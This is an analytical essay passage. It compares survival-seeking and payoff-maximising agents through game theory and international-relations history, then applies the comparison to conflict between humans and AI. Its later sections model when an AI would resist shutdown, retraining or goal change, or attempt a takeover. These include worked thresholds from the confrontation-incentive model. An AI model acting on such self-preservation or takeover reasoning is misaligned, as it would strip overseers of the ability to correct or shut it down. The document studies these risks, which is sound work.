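This threat works because the players want to be the only survivor. If they wanted only to stay alive, ending the truel with three survivors would satisfy all of them. Peace would then be an equilibrium, and the weakest would have no reason to shoot. As in a two-player game of survival, the value of a stalemate can matter more than how well each side fights.

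### When rivals preserve a weak state

Shubik thought a weak country could gain from standing between two strong ones in conflict. But strong countries can join forces and divide a weak one. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose studied this choice in *The Balance of Power* (1989). In their model, states try to gain resources, but only in ways that do not endanger their survival.

In a simple version of the theory, the states hold 100 units between them, and any group with more than half can defeat the others and take what they have. A state that puts survival first will not help another get more than 50 units, because the larger state could then ruin all the rest. So 50 units is the most that any state can hope to get.

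Suppose three states have 45, 35 and 20 units. The two stronger states could divide the weakest and finish with 50 each. The weakest can prevent this by giving the strongest 5 units first. The strongest then has 50, as much as it would have had after the attack, so it no longer has a reason to take part. The middle state can't win without the strongest, so the weakest survives with 15 units. Concessions to a rival can lead to further demands, as in Fearon's model of territory taken slice by slice, but here they stop when the strongest reaches 50 because the other states would not allow it to gain more.

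With more states, a weak one may have too little to offer. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose call a state *essential* if some group can win with it but not without it. Compare two systems in which the weakest state has 5 units:

| Resources of the four states | Can the second and third win without the weakest? | Can the weakest bring the strongest to 50? | Result for the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 28, 21, 5 | No, they have 49 | Yes, by giving up 4 | Survives with 1 |
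| 40, 30, 25, 5 | Yes, they have 55 | No, it would need to give up 10 | The others can divide it |

The answers in the second and third columns always go together. If the two middle states together have less than half of the total, the strongest and weakest together have more than half, so the weakest can bring the strongest to 50 and still have something left. In a three-state system where no state holds half, any two states have a majority, so every state is essential.

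The weak state's safety depends on how much its rivals want to avoid ruin. In the three-state example, a payoff-maximising middle state that would lose little payoff if ruined might help the strongest state pass 50 in return for a large enough immediate gain, even if it expected to be the next victim. A middle state that seeks survival would refuse, however large the gain.

The theory assumes that everyone can measure power accurately, that the larger side always wins, and that a state can hand over resources before an attack begins. Under the theory, powerful states can also destroy a weak one while keeping the balance among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did to Poland in three partitions between 1772 and 1795.

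## Telling a survival-seeker from a payoff-maximiser

A weak state between stronger ones needs to know which of them would risk ruin for a gain. It can see their actions but not their goals, and a payoff-maximiser often has good reason to act like a survival-seeker.

### How patience hides the difference

Ruin costs a payoff-maximiser its future earnings. If it earns w units a period and gives each period d times the weight of the one before (its *discount factor*), it loses

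w + dw + d²w + … = w/(1 − d).

This is its cost of ruin, K, if it has nothing else to lose. A patient agent has a d close to 1, so its K is large. Suppose w is 10 and the agent can gain 5 extra units immediately by risking ruin. It takes the risk only if the chance of ruin multiplied by K is less than 5.

| Discount factor (d) | Cost of ruin (K) | Largest risk it accepts for 5 units |
|---|---|---|
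| 0.5 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

A survival-seeker safely above its threshold refuses all of these risks. The two most patient payoff-maximisers also refuse every offer with a 1% risk. An observer who sees only those offers refused can conclude that the agent is not impatient, but not that it values survival for its own sake. Agents with very different goals may all protect their existence this way, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

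The loss is smaller than w/(1 − d) if the agent is likely to be ruined soon anyway. With a 10% background risk of ruin each period, the future of the agent with a d of 0.99 is worth 10/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 92 units, and it accepts a risk of up to 5.4% for the same 5 units. A survival-seeker in the same danger still refuses any extra risk, so the two types are easier to tell apart in dangerous conditions than in safe ones.

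### The security dilemma

States have faced this problem for centuries. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the *security dilemma* as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. A foreign government could not tell from the ships alone whether Britain was building them to protect its own shipping or to attack others.

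In *Rational Theory of International Politics*, Glaser distinguishes states motivated by security from those motivated by "greed". A security-seeking state resembles a survival-seeker, and a greedy, or expansionist, state resembles a payoff-maximiser whose payoff is territory or power. The match is imperfect because a payoff-maximiser may be content with what it has, while a survival-seeker may expand if it can't feed itself within its borders. Jervis partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia by its need for secure supplies.

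Fear of ruin can make a peaceful state act like an aggressive one. Suppose a security-seeking state gets 2 if it and its neighbour both disarm, 1 if only the neighbour does, 0 if neither does and −K if it disarms alone. If it thinks the neighbour will disarm with probability t, disarming is better when

2t − K(1 − t) > t, or t > K/(1 + K).

It needs to be more than 50% confident with K = 1, more than 90% with K = 9, and more than 99% with K = 99. A survival-seeker has to be certain if disarming alone means ruin and staying armed is safe. Jervis makes the same point about a hunter who will starve unless he eats today, and who may chase a rabbit instead of helping to trap a stag, even if he prefers stag and trusts his companions. Most states have more room for error. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared that war would ruin England: "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation."

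### Waltz, Mearsheimer and the worst case

Kenneth Waltz assumed in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states seek to ensure their survival, since they need it to achieve almost any other goal. The assumption doesn't distinguish survival-seekers from payoff-maximisers, because Waltz allowed for states that want to conquer the world as well as states that want to be left alone. He also accepted that a state might value something above its survival, such as a merger with another state.

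John Mearsheimer drew a stronger conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumed that survival is the main goal of great powers, that each has some ability to attack, that none can be sure of the others' intentions and that no higher authority protects them. He argued that the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else, so even a state that wants only to survive will try to gain power relative to its rivals. If he is right, survival-seekers and expansionists behave alike, so an attempt to gain power is no evidence of what a state wants.

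Critics have objected to several steps in this argument. Randall Schweller pointed out in 1996 that states that all want only security, and know this about one another, have nothing to fear, so the argument needs some real expansionists, or at least a suspicion that they exist. A state that wants to survive also has to weigh the risk that a coalition will form against its bid for dominance. Jervis notes that single dominant powers, such as Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany, have waged most of the major campaigns of expansion, while coalitions usually defend the existing order.

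A survival-seeker also has little reason to assume the worst whatever the evidence. If it did, it might start a war it had a 30% chance of losing to guard against a 5% chance that its neighbour was hostile. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) concludes that worst-case reasoning fails as a theory of rational states, but accepts that it might still describe how real leaders think.

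### What arming and inspection reveal

Bayes' rule shows how far one action should change an observer's opinion. The observer starts with the odds that a state is a survival-seeker rather than an expansionist, then multiplies them by

(probability that a survival-seeker would act this way) / (probability that an expansionist would).

Suppose a state is equally likely to be a survival-seeker or an expansionist. If survival-seekers arm with probability 0.9 and expansionists always arm, seeing the state arm lowers the chance that it is a survival-seeker only from 50% to 47%. Now suppose that survival-seekers accept a costly inspection with probability 0.6 and expansionists with probability 0.1. Starting again from even odds, seeing the state accept inspection raises the chance that it is a survival-seeker to 86%.

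| What the observer sees | Chance that the state is a survival-seeker |
|---|---|
| It arms | 47% |
| It does not arm | 100% |
| It accepts inspection | 86% |
| It refuses inspection | 31% |
| It arms and accepts inspection | 84% |

The last row assumes that, within each type, arming does not affect the decision about inspection. Restraint would identify an agent as a survival-seeker, but only a tenth of survival-seekers show it. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) contains a fuller model of an arms race, in which a build-up increases fear even if everyone is rational. Weak states, and those that an arms race or war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to show their good intentions by not arming.

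The fall from 50% to 47% is small, but real governments have often drawn much stronger conclusions. In 1949, during Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no country had reason to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common mistake. A government that knows its own arms are defensive assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it takes any objection or countermeasure as proof of hostility. In the example, an observer that thought survival-seekers armed only 10% of the time would cut its estimate that the rival was a survival-seeker from 50% to 9% after seeing the same build-up.

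Whether arming reveals a state's goals also depends on the weapons. Forts can't occupy foreign territory, while mobile heavy guns are especially useful for breaking through forts. Jervis argues that when such differences are clear and defence is reasonably cheap, security-seeking states can recognise each other because they can buy different weapons than aggressors do. When defensive and offensive forces look the same and attacking is easier than defending, even peaceful states have to prepare to attack. He thought Europe before the First World War came close to this second case.

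Defensive weapons are weak evidence of defensive aims. Hitler built a line of forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister reportedly said that once it was finished, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could no longer enter Germany. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on anti-aircraft missiles that protected its advancing troops.

### Choosing a signal that only one type will send

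The inspection is informative because an expansionist would lose more by accepting it. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes use a two-round version of Kydd's model with these payoffs.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
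|---|---|---|
| Security-seeker cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Security-seeker defects | 1 | 0 |
| Expansionist cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Expansionist defects | 2 | 0 |

The second round has these payoffs, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by f, the relative size of its stakes. Each side thinks the other is a security-seeker with probability t. Suppose security-seekers cooperate in the first round, expansionists defect, and two players cooperate in the second round only if both did so in the first. This is an equilibrium if neither type gains by imitating the other:

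1. An expansionist that defects in the first round gets 2f from a security-seeker and nothing afterwards, or 2ft on average.
2. If it cooperates instead, a security-seeker gives it f and then trusts it, so it can take 2 in the second round. Another expansionist costs it f. Its average is t(f + 2) − (1 − t)f, which is less than 2ft when f is above 2t.
3. A security-seeker that cooperates gets t(2f + 2) − (1 − t)f on average, and one that defects gets tf. When t is below one half, cooperating is better if f is below 2t/(1 − 2t).

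If trust is 20%, the first-round stakes must therefore be between 0.40 and 0.67 of the second-round stakes. Expansionists will cooperate to win trust for the bigger round if the first-round stakes are lower than this, and security-seekers will be afraid to cooperate if they are higher. Kydd proved that a suitable range exists however little the sides trust each other, but it can be very narrow. At 1% trust, it runs from 0.0200 to 0.0204.

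A greater fear of exploitation also narrows the range of stakes. If an agent loses 10 instead of 1 by cooperating with a defector, and trust is 20%, the stakes must lie between about 0.049 and 0.051. A survival-seeker won't take part if any exploitation would ruin it. The two sides must first find something to cooperate on where a loss would destroy neither of them, which is one reason Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into a series of small ones.

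Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. Cooperation built the most trust at intermediate stakes, as predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the model. Players still had considerable uncertainty after even the best signals, and two benign players often competed anyway. Reassurance was harder when initial trust was low.

*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives further reasons why proving peaceful intentions is harder than proving a willingness to fight. The available signals often make even an honest state more vulnerable, so it may not send them. A state may also cooperate on an issue it cares little about, which reveals nothing about its aims elsewhere. And a rising power can behave well while weak and wait until others can no longer restrain it. If a rising expansionist accepted inspection with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, acceptance would raise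 the estimate only from 50% to 55%.

### Inferring goals from play

An observer can try to infer an opponent's payoffs from a long record of its moves, a problem known as *inverse game theory*. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that many different payoffs always fit the same behaviour. For example, a player that gets zero from every outcome has no reason to change its strategy, so zero payoffs are consistent with any equilibrium.

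In the guard game, for example, a payoff-maximising guard that counts ruin as a loss of 49 behaves the same way as a guard that caps its risk of ruin at 1%. Both go outside half the time, and in both cases the opponent attacks 2% of the time, so an observer couldn't tell which guard was playing, however many rounds they watched. Doubling the guard's reward for going outside could reveal the difference, because it would double the payoff-maximiser's incentive to take risks but leave the other guard's cap unchanged.

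More data also help less when the important events are rare. An observer can infer a payoff-maximising guard's K only from how rarely its opponent attacks. If 200 rounds pass without an attack, the observer can be 95% confident that K is at least 66, but it could just as well be a million. Barbara and colleagues found a similar mathematical difficulty. A player that occasionally takes an action in equilibrium must be indifferent between it and its usual choice, but a player that never takes it may strictly prefer the usual choice. If a player takes the action once in 1,000 rounds on average, an observer needs nearly 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing it. They proved that no fixed number of observations is enough if the action can be arbitrarily rare. They therefore recommend estimating the whole set of payoffs that fit the observations and narrowing it later with other information.

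Most researchers instead add assumptions that pick out one answer. A common choice is *quantal response*, in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In its standard form, the probability of choosing option A divided by the probability of choosing option B is

exp(λ × [payoff from A − payoff from B]),

where a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, studied games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Earlier researchers had found it very hard to learn the goals of a perfectly rational responder. Mistakes help because their frequency shows how close the player came to choosing differently.

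For a payoff-maximiser with a K of 1,000 and a λ of 1, a 1% risk of ruin lowers the expected payoff by 10 units, so it should refuse the risk for a reward of 5 or 9 units. But it accepts by mistake 0.7% of the time when the reward is 5 and 27% of the time when it is 9. A survival-seeker that makes mistakes about its chance of survival errs equally often at both rewards, because the risk is the same. The observer can therefore tell the two apart even at rewards that an error-free payoff-maximiser would refuse.

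*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which behaviour of this kind is consistent with only one set of rewards. These conclusions depend on the assumed pattern of mistakes. An agent with half the λ and twice the payoffs would make the same choices, so an observer who doesn't know how careful an agent is can't tell how much it cares about the outcome. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) addresses this by estimating the rewards and the degree of rationality together.

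It also helps if observers vary their own behaviour. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) describes two-armed slot machines that hide a reward behind one arm in each round. If a player chooses arms by tossing a coin, friendly, hostile and indifferent machines all pay out half the time, because there is no pattern to reward or exploit. If the player pulls one arm 500 times and then the other 500 times, the paper's formula gives an average payout of 50% for the indifferent machine, 72% for the friendly one and 28% for the hostile one. This method detects how an opponent treats the player, but a hostile opponent could still be either a survival-seeker or a payoff-maximiser.

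### Choices that separate the two

A good test changes something that matters to only one of the two types. Suppose an observer wants to know which type an agent is. The agent is well above its survival threshold and earns 10 units a period. If it is a payoff-maximiser, its d is 0.99, so its K is 1,000.

The observer could offer the agent a favourable bet with a small chance of ruin, such as 50 units for a 1% risk. A payoff-maximiser gains 40 units on average by accepting (50 minus an expected loss of 10), while a survival-seeker refuses. But a payoff-maximiser may also refuse if it values a reputation for caution at more than 40 units, as a weak firm that fears predation could. If the offer were 500 units, it would give up 490 on average by refusing. Even with a large offer, the observer hands over the units only if the agent accepts and so reveals its type. A refusal is harder to interpret,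 since a payoff-maximiser also turns down the 50 units if it suspects that the real risk is above 5%.

Another test is to offer the agent a buyout that ends its existence but meets its other goals. For example, the owners of a firm may sell it to a buyer who will close it, and in 1990 East Germany's parliament voted to join West Germany, which ended the East German state. The payoff-maximiser in the example accepts any price above 1,000 units, since it then has no further use for survival, while a survival-seeker refuses any price. However, a payoff-maximiser may also refuse, either to hold out for more money or because it doubts that the buyer will pay once it is gone. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of payment, it needs an offer of more than 2,000. A survival-seeker can pass as a payoff-maximiser by accepting a deal that it expects to escape before the deal takes effect. The test is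 convincing only if the agent believes that the payment is certain and that its end is irreversible.

The observer could also change the stakes without changing the odds of survival. If the agent's future earnings fall from 10 units a period to 2, the payoff-maximiser's K falls from 1,000 to 200. A 1% risk of ruin then lowers its expected payoff by 2 units instead of 10, so it will take that risk for 5 units, which it used to refuse. The survival-seeker still refuses, provided it can survive on the lower income. A payoff-maximiser can fake this by refusing too, which gives up only 3 units each time. Tests with such small stakes therefore work best when the agent doesn't know anyone is watching. Even then, an agent that follows a fixed habit will look like a survival-seeker because it doesn't respond to the change.

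On the first test, it is harder for a survival-seeker to imitate a payoff-maximiser than the reverse, because the survival-seeker would have to accept a real risk of ruin. It would do so only if the deception reduced some other danger by more. A payoff-maximiser imitating a survival-seeker gives up only payoff, so an accepted risk is usually better evidence of an agent's goal than a refused one. However, an agent below its threshold may take a desperate gamble whichever goal it has.

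### The cost of guessing wrong

Misjudging a rival's type can cause a war or an unnecessary concession. In the earlier bargaining example, based on Fearon's model, A wins a war with probability 0.3, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and B makes a single offer. The table shows what B loses by misjudging A.

| A's real goal | What B thinks A wants | B's offer | Result | B's loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
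| Payoff | Survival, with a share of 0.1 | 0.1 | War | 0.2 |
| Payoff | Survival, with a share of 0.3 | 0.3 | Peace | 0.1 |
| Survival, with a share of 0.1 | Payoff | 0.2 | Peace | 0.1 |
| Survival, with a share of 0.3 | Payoff | 0.2 | War | 0.1 |

In the last case, A also faces a 70% chance of ruin in a war that an extra 0.1 of the prize would have prevented.

Because of the security dilemma, treating a frightened state as an aggressor can lead over time to an arms race that makes both sides less safe. But Jervis warns that a government too aware of this danger may mistake an aggressor for a frightened state. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security, but it helped bring disaster to Europe.

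How confident an observer should be before it offers reassurance depends on these costs. Suppose that confronting a survival-seeker costs 40 units, confronting an expansionist costs 20, and reassuring an expansionist costs 100. Reassuring a survival-seeker costs nothing. If p is the chance that the rival is a survival-seeker, reassurance is cheaper on average when

100(1 − p) < 40p + 20(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

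A payoff-maximising observer should therefore confront a state that has armed (p = 47%) and reassure one that has accepted inspection (p = 86%). An observer that seeks only to survive may decide differently on the same evidence. Suppose confrontation carries a 5% risk of ruin with either type, while reassurance carries a 40% risk if the rival is an expansionist and none otherwise. The survival-seeking observer should then offer reassurance only if p is above 87.5%, so it would narrowly choose to confront even the state that has accepted inspection.

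## Modelling AI systems as adversaries

To tell whether an AI system puts survival first, an observer has to decide what would count as its ruin. This is usually clear for an animal or a firm but less clear for an AI system, because its behaviour comes from its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds the weights can run them on many computers at once. Developers can also stop a copy and restart it later, or change its goals by training it further.

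| What has to continue | What would ruin the system | What it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| One running process | Switching off that process | The loss of every other copy |
| The stored weights | Deleting every copy of the weights | Years of inactivity |
| At least one running copy | Switching off all copies | The loss of any single copy |
| A line of successors | An end to new versions | Replacement by a newer version |
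| Its present goals | Retraining | Replacement by another system with the same goals |

The choice of what the AI is trying to preserve changes its survival threshold, which can determine whether there is a conflict. Suppose an AI system and a group of humans dispute a stock of computing power. As in the earlier example based on Fearon's model, the AI would win a conflict with probability 0.3, and the humans would give up as much as 0.4 of the stock to avoid one. If the AI seeks only to preserve its weights, it will settle for almost nothing, because storing them takes very little computing power. Running one copy might take 0.01 of the stock, which the humans would also concede. But if the AI wants to keep all its current processes running, and they use half of the stock, no deal is possible because the humans won't give up that much. An AI that wants to keep its goals may fight if the humans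 insist on retraining it, even if it has all the computing power it needs, because fighting gives it a 30% chance of keeping those goals and accepting retraining gives it none.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This would satisfy a system that wants only to have its weights preserved, if it believed the promise, but not one that wants to keep running.

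Copies can also change an AI system's odds of survival. If an accident has a 90% chance of destroying each of 20 copies, and their fates are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one survives. But 20 copies are no safer than one if a single command deletes them all. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest treating copies that have identical goals and can coordinate as one decision-maker. This makes sense if all the copies want the same result in the world. But if each copy wants its own process to keep running, they are rivals for hardware, even though their goals would be described in the same words.

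### Why most goals favour staying in operation

An AI system can act as if it values survival for its own sake even if it doesn't. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove any while it is off. This argument, known as the argument for instrumental convergence, implies that the system has a reason to make sure something continues to pursue its goal, but that need not be the system itself. The theorem-prover should prefer to be deleted if a better prover would replace it.

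Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves between states and earns a reward that depends on its current state. Suppose shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among nine others. If these ten states are randomly assigned different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in only 10% of the possible assignments, so staying on is best in the other 90%. Their theorem extends this counting argument to larger problems in which one choice leaves open more outcomes of a similar kind than another.

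The theorem assumes an optimal agent that can see the full state of its environment, and an environment with the right symmetries. The results about long-run outcomes also require a patient agent. "Most" goals means most ways of assigning rewards to states, but developers do not choose goals at random, and training does not generally produce optimal agents. Turner later warned against using the theorem to predict what training will produce. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, also examines agents with randomly chosen desires. It finds a bias towards preserving those desires and keeping options open, but no general bias towards self-preservation.

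These replies weaken the claim that dangerous behaviour follows from rationality alone. They are less reassuring about systems that developers train to complete long projects, because shutdown would interfere with most of those projects.

### Bargaining between humans and AI

Three published models of conflict between humans and AI treat the AI as a payoff-maximiser. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein has the AI maximise its expected share of some resources. Salib and Goldstein have it pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) gives it a stream of rewards that ends if humans shut it down.

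In Goldstein's model, the AI wins a war with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the resources. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share is between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what humans expect to get from war, not the most they would give the AI to avoid it. If p is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44.

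The range disappears if the two sides disagree too much about who would win. When d is 0.2, this happens if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points above the humans' estimate. For example, an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance demands at least 0.40, while humans who put its chance at 20% offer no more than 0.36. Goldstein expects large disagreements because test scores are weak evidence of military strength and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. Humans may also assume that machines will always obey.

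A survival-seeking AI would not go to war over this disagreement, because it would accept any settlement it trusted to keep it above its survival threshold. Humans would instead need to know that threshold.

The AI's goal also affects how dangerous it is for the AI to grow stronger. Suppose the resources yield 1 unit a year for two years, war destroys a fifth of the yield in both years, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 10% this year to 90% next year. If the humans attack now, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units. If they wait, a payoff-maximising AI can get 0.72 units next year by fighting, so the humans can keep at most 1 + 0.28 = 1.28 units. This is less than 1.44, so they attack now. But if the AI seeks only to survive and needs 0.1 units a year, the humans can keep 0.9 each year, or 1.8 in total, and have no reason to attack. This calculation assumes that the humans make the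 offers. An AI that put survival first and payoff second could use its new strength to demand more, if that didn't risk war.

Goldstein points out that an agreement can itself shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later negotiation. A payoff-maximiser would want compensation for that. A survival-seeker might not object if switching it off left its weights intact, but would need a very reliable promise if shutdown meant deletion.

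He also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. Human armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because the enemy also has its own to lose, but an AI may have neither. In his example, limited war is worth 0.4 to each side if both hold back and nothing to a side that holds back alone. Total war is worth 0.3 against an enemy that holds back and 0.1 against one that doesn't. A payoff-maximiser holds back if it is more than 50% confident that its enemy will. If a survival-seeker can be ruined only by holding back alone, it has to be certain that its enemy will hold back too, as in the security dilemma.

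Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. He also suggests giving AI systems a physical territory or a role in democratic politics. A territory might help limit a war, but it would also strengthen the AI, and his account of power shifts implies that this added strength could provoke an attack. His analysis excludes systems so much stronger than humans that they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

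### Rights, contracts and repeated trade

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law puts humans and a misaligned AI in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They define an attack on the AI as anything that stops it from pursuing its goal, including shutdown, retraining and total control.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans: 5,000; AI: 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans: 0; AI: 5,000 | 3,000 each |

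Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000. Threatening the AI with legal penalties has little effect if it already expects humans to delete it.

One possible remedy is to give the AI a legal right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make it work for them, but they would have to leave it something. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans then get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both sides, because humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, and the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey. Humans might also withdraw the right later.

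Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to fight would be useless, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing power in return for a new vaccine. Each trade would benefit both sides, and a side that attacked would give up all future trades.

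A simple calculation shows how much trade this might take. Suppose peace gives each side 3,000 now and a further g in every later period, and both have a discount factor of δ. Peace is worth more than a one-sided attack when

g × δ/(1 − δ) > 2,000.

δ must be above 0.952 if g is 100, and above 0.995 if g is 10. Even then, trade makes peace possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to attack immediately, attacking still gives each side 1,000 instead of nothing.

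A survival-seeking AI values trade only if it makes the AI safer, for example by letting it rent its own computers or by giving its customers a reason to protect it. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of surviving if it attacks first. It keeps the peace if peace gives it a 95% chance of survival and attacks if peace gives it 85%, regardless of how much it could earn from trade.

The right that Salib and Goldstein consider too weak may therefore work better with an AI that seeks survival. In the example where a one-sided attack is worth 3,999, suppose storing the AI's weights safely lowers humans' payoff by only 10. If the AI counts storage as survival, humans can store the weights and still get 3,989. The AI obeys if it thinks it is more likely to survive by relying on the promise than by fighting. The main problem is still whether humans would keep their word as the AI grew stronger.

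### When trade stops protecting humans

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) raises a serious objection to relying on trade. Suppose humans need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will give them that much in exchange only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without their help. Making the AI more productive doesn't change this threshold, because its output alone and its output with humans rise by the same proportion. If the AI can do everything itself, humans have to be able to impose losses of more than a fifth of its output. As its output grows, a loss of fixed size becomes too small to protect them.

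Salib and Goldstein expect humans to stay useful for a long time because of *comparative advantage*. An AI that is better at every task may still gain by leaving some tasks to humans and concentrating on the others. They also limit their argument to systems of roughly human-level power. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows that humans add something to the AI's output, but not that they add enough to cover the resources they need. Farmers and carriers in the United States got rid of most of their horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them.

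An AI's dependence on people also protects only those who control something it can't get elsewhere. If several groups can supply the same chips or labour, they compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controlled a vital input could do well while everyone else became poorer.

Mohseni concludes that an AI that no longer needs humans must care about them, and that it must be almost perfectly aligned if its appetite for resources has no limit. The second claim may not apply to a survival-seeker. If it is completely safe with 70% of all resources, it loses nothing by leaving humans the other 30%, so even slight concern for them would be enough to make it do so. But if every extra unit of resources makes it a little safer, its appetite also has no limit.

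Punishment also affects the two types differently. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned AI that can buy or steal zinc will buy it if the punishment for theft is severe enough and humans would lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it pass. A survival-seeker would ignore a fine that left it above its threshold. If it needed the zinc to survive and couldn't afford it, it would steal regardless of the penalty, like the desperate agents in De Courson and Nettle's model.

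Another concern is that property would help a misaligned AI prepare for a later attack. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this objection to "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems could own assets. It replies that courts could confiscate the assets or dissolve the entity, and that misaligned systems would otherwise gather resources in less visible ways. Other A-corps that benefited from trade would also have a reason to stop a rogue one. These safeguards depend on the courts remaining stronger than the AI.

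### The confrontation incentive

Saklakov asks when an AI would gain by taking control from humans. The AI earns r in each step while it is running. If it cooperates, humans shut it down permanently with probability p in each step. If it takes over, it pays a one-time cost C, earns nothing in that step and then runs forever without danger. With a discount factor of δ, the two choices are worth

takeover: −C + δr/(1 − δ)

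cooperation: r/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

The *confrontation incentive*, Δ, is the value of takeover minus the value of cooperation. With r = 1, δ = 0.99 and a shutdown risk p of 1%, takeover is worth 99 − C and cooperation is worth 50.25, so the AI takes over if C is below 48.75. With δ = 0.9 and p = 10%, it takes over only if C is below about 3.74. If takeover has no cost (C = 0), Δ is positive when δ is above 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 for p = 1%.

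Saklakov then argues that peace can't be stable if Δ is zero or more, because humans would foresee a takeover and shut the AI down first. If Δ is negative, the AI prefers to cooperate as long as humans trust it, and peace can be an equilibrium.

The argument fails when Δ is zero. The AI then gains nothing by fighting, and humans gain nothing by shutting down an AI that cooperates, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium. Saklakov's informal proof assumes that an indifferent AI will fight. Even when Δ is negative, an AI may attack if it expects humans to shut it down anyway.

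The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, that the risk of shutdown never changes, and that there is one AI and one united group of humans. To relax the first assumption, suppose the AI loses nothing if a takeover succeeds but is permanently shut down if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the AI to try. The payoff-maximiser has r = 1 and δ = 0.99. The survival-seekers want to be running after 100 or 1,000 steps, so they compare the chance of success with (1 − p)^100 or (1 − p)^1,000.

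| Risk of shutdown per step | Payoff-maximiser | Survival-seeker, 100 steps | Survival-seeker, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | Never tries | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | Never tries | Never tries | Never tries |

An AI system that plays to survive and looks far ahead can be more dangerous than one that plays for payoff, because even a small ongoing risk of shutdown adds up to a large one over time. Making a takeover use up more resources deters the system playing for payoff, but it deters the one playing to survive only if the loss threatens its survival. Reducing the risk of shutdown gives both less reason to attempt a takeover, but it also leaves humans with less control.

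Neither type has a reason to fight in the last row, because a takeover in this model only protects the AI from shutdown. If a takeover also doubled the AI's reward to 2 per step, it would be worth 198 − C to the payoff-maximiser, compared with 100 for cooperating. If C was below 98, the payoff-maximiser would attack humans who posed no threat to it, while the survival-seeker would still leave them alone. Humans therefore can't make every AI peaceful by promising not to shut it down.

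### Changing what the AI wants

Saklakov models an aligned AI as having an effectively infinite cost of confrontation. Other researchers have proposed more limited changes to an AI's objective.

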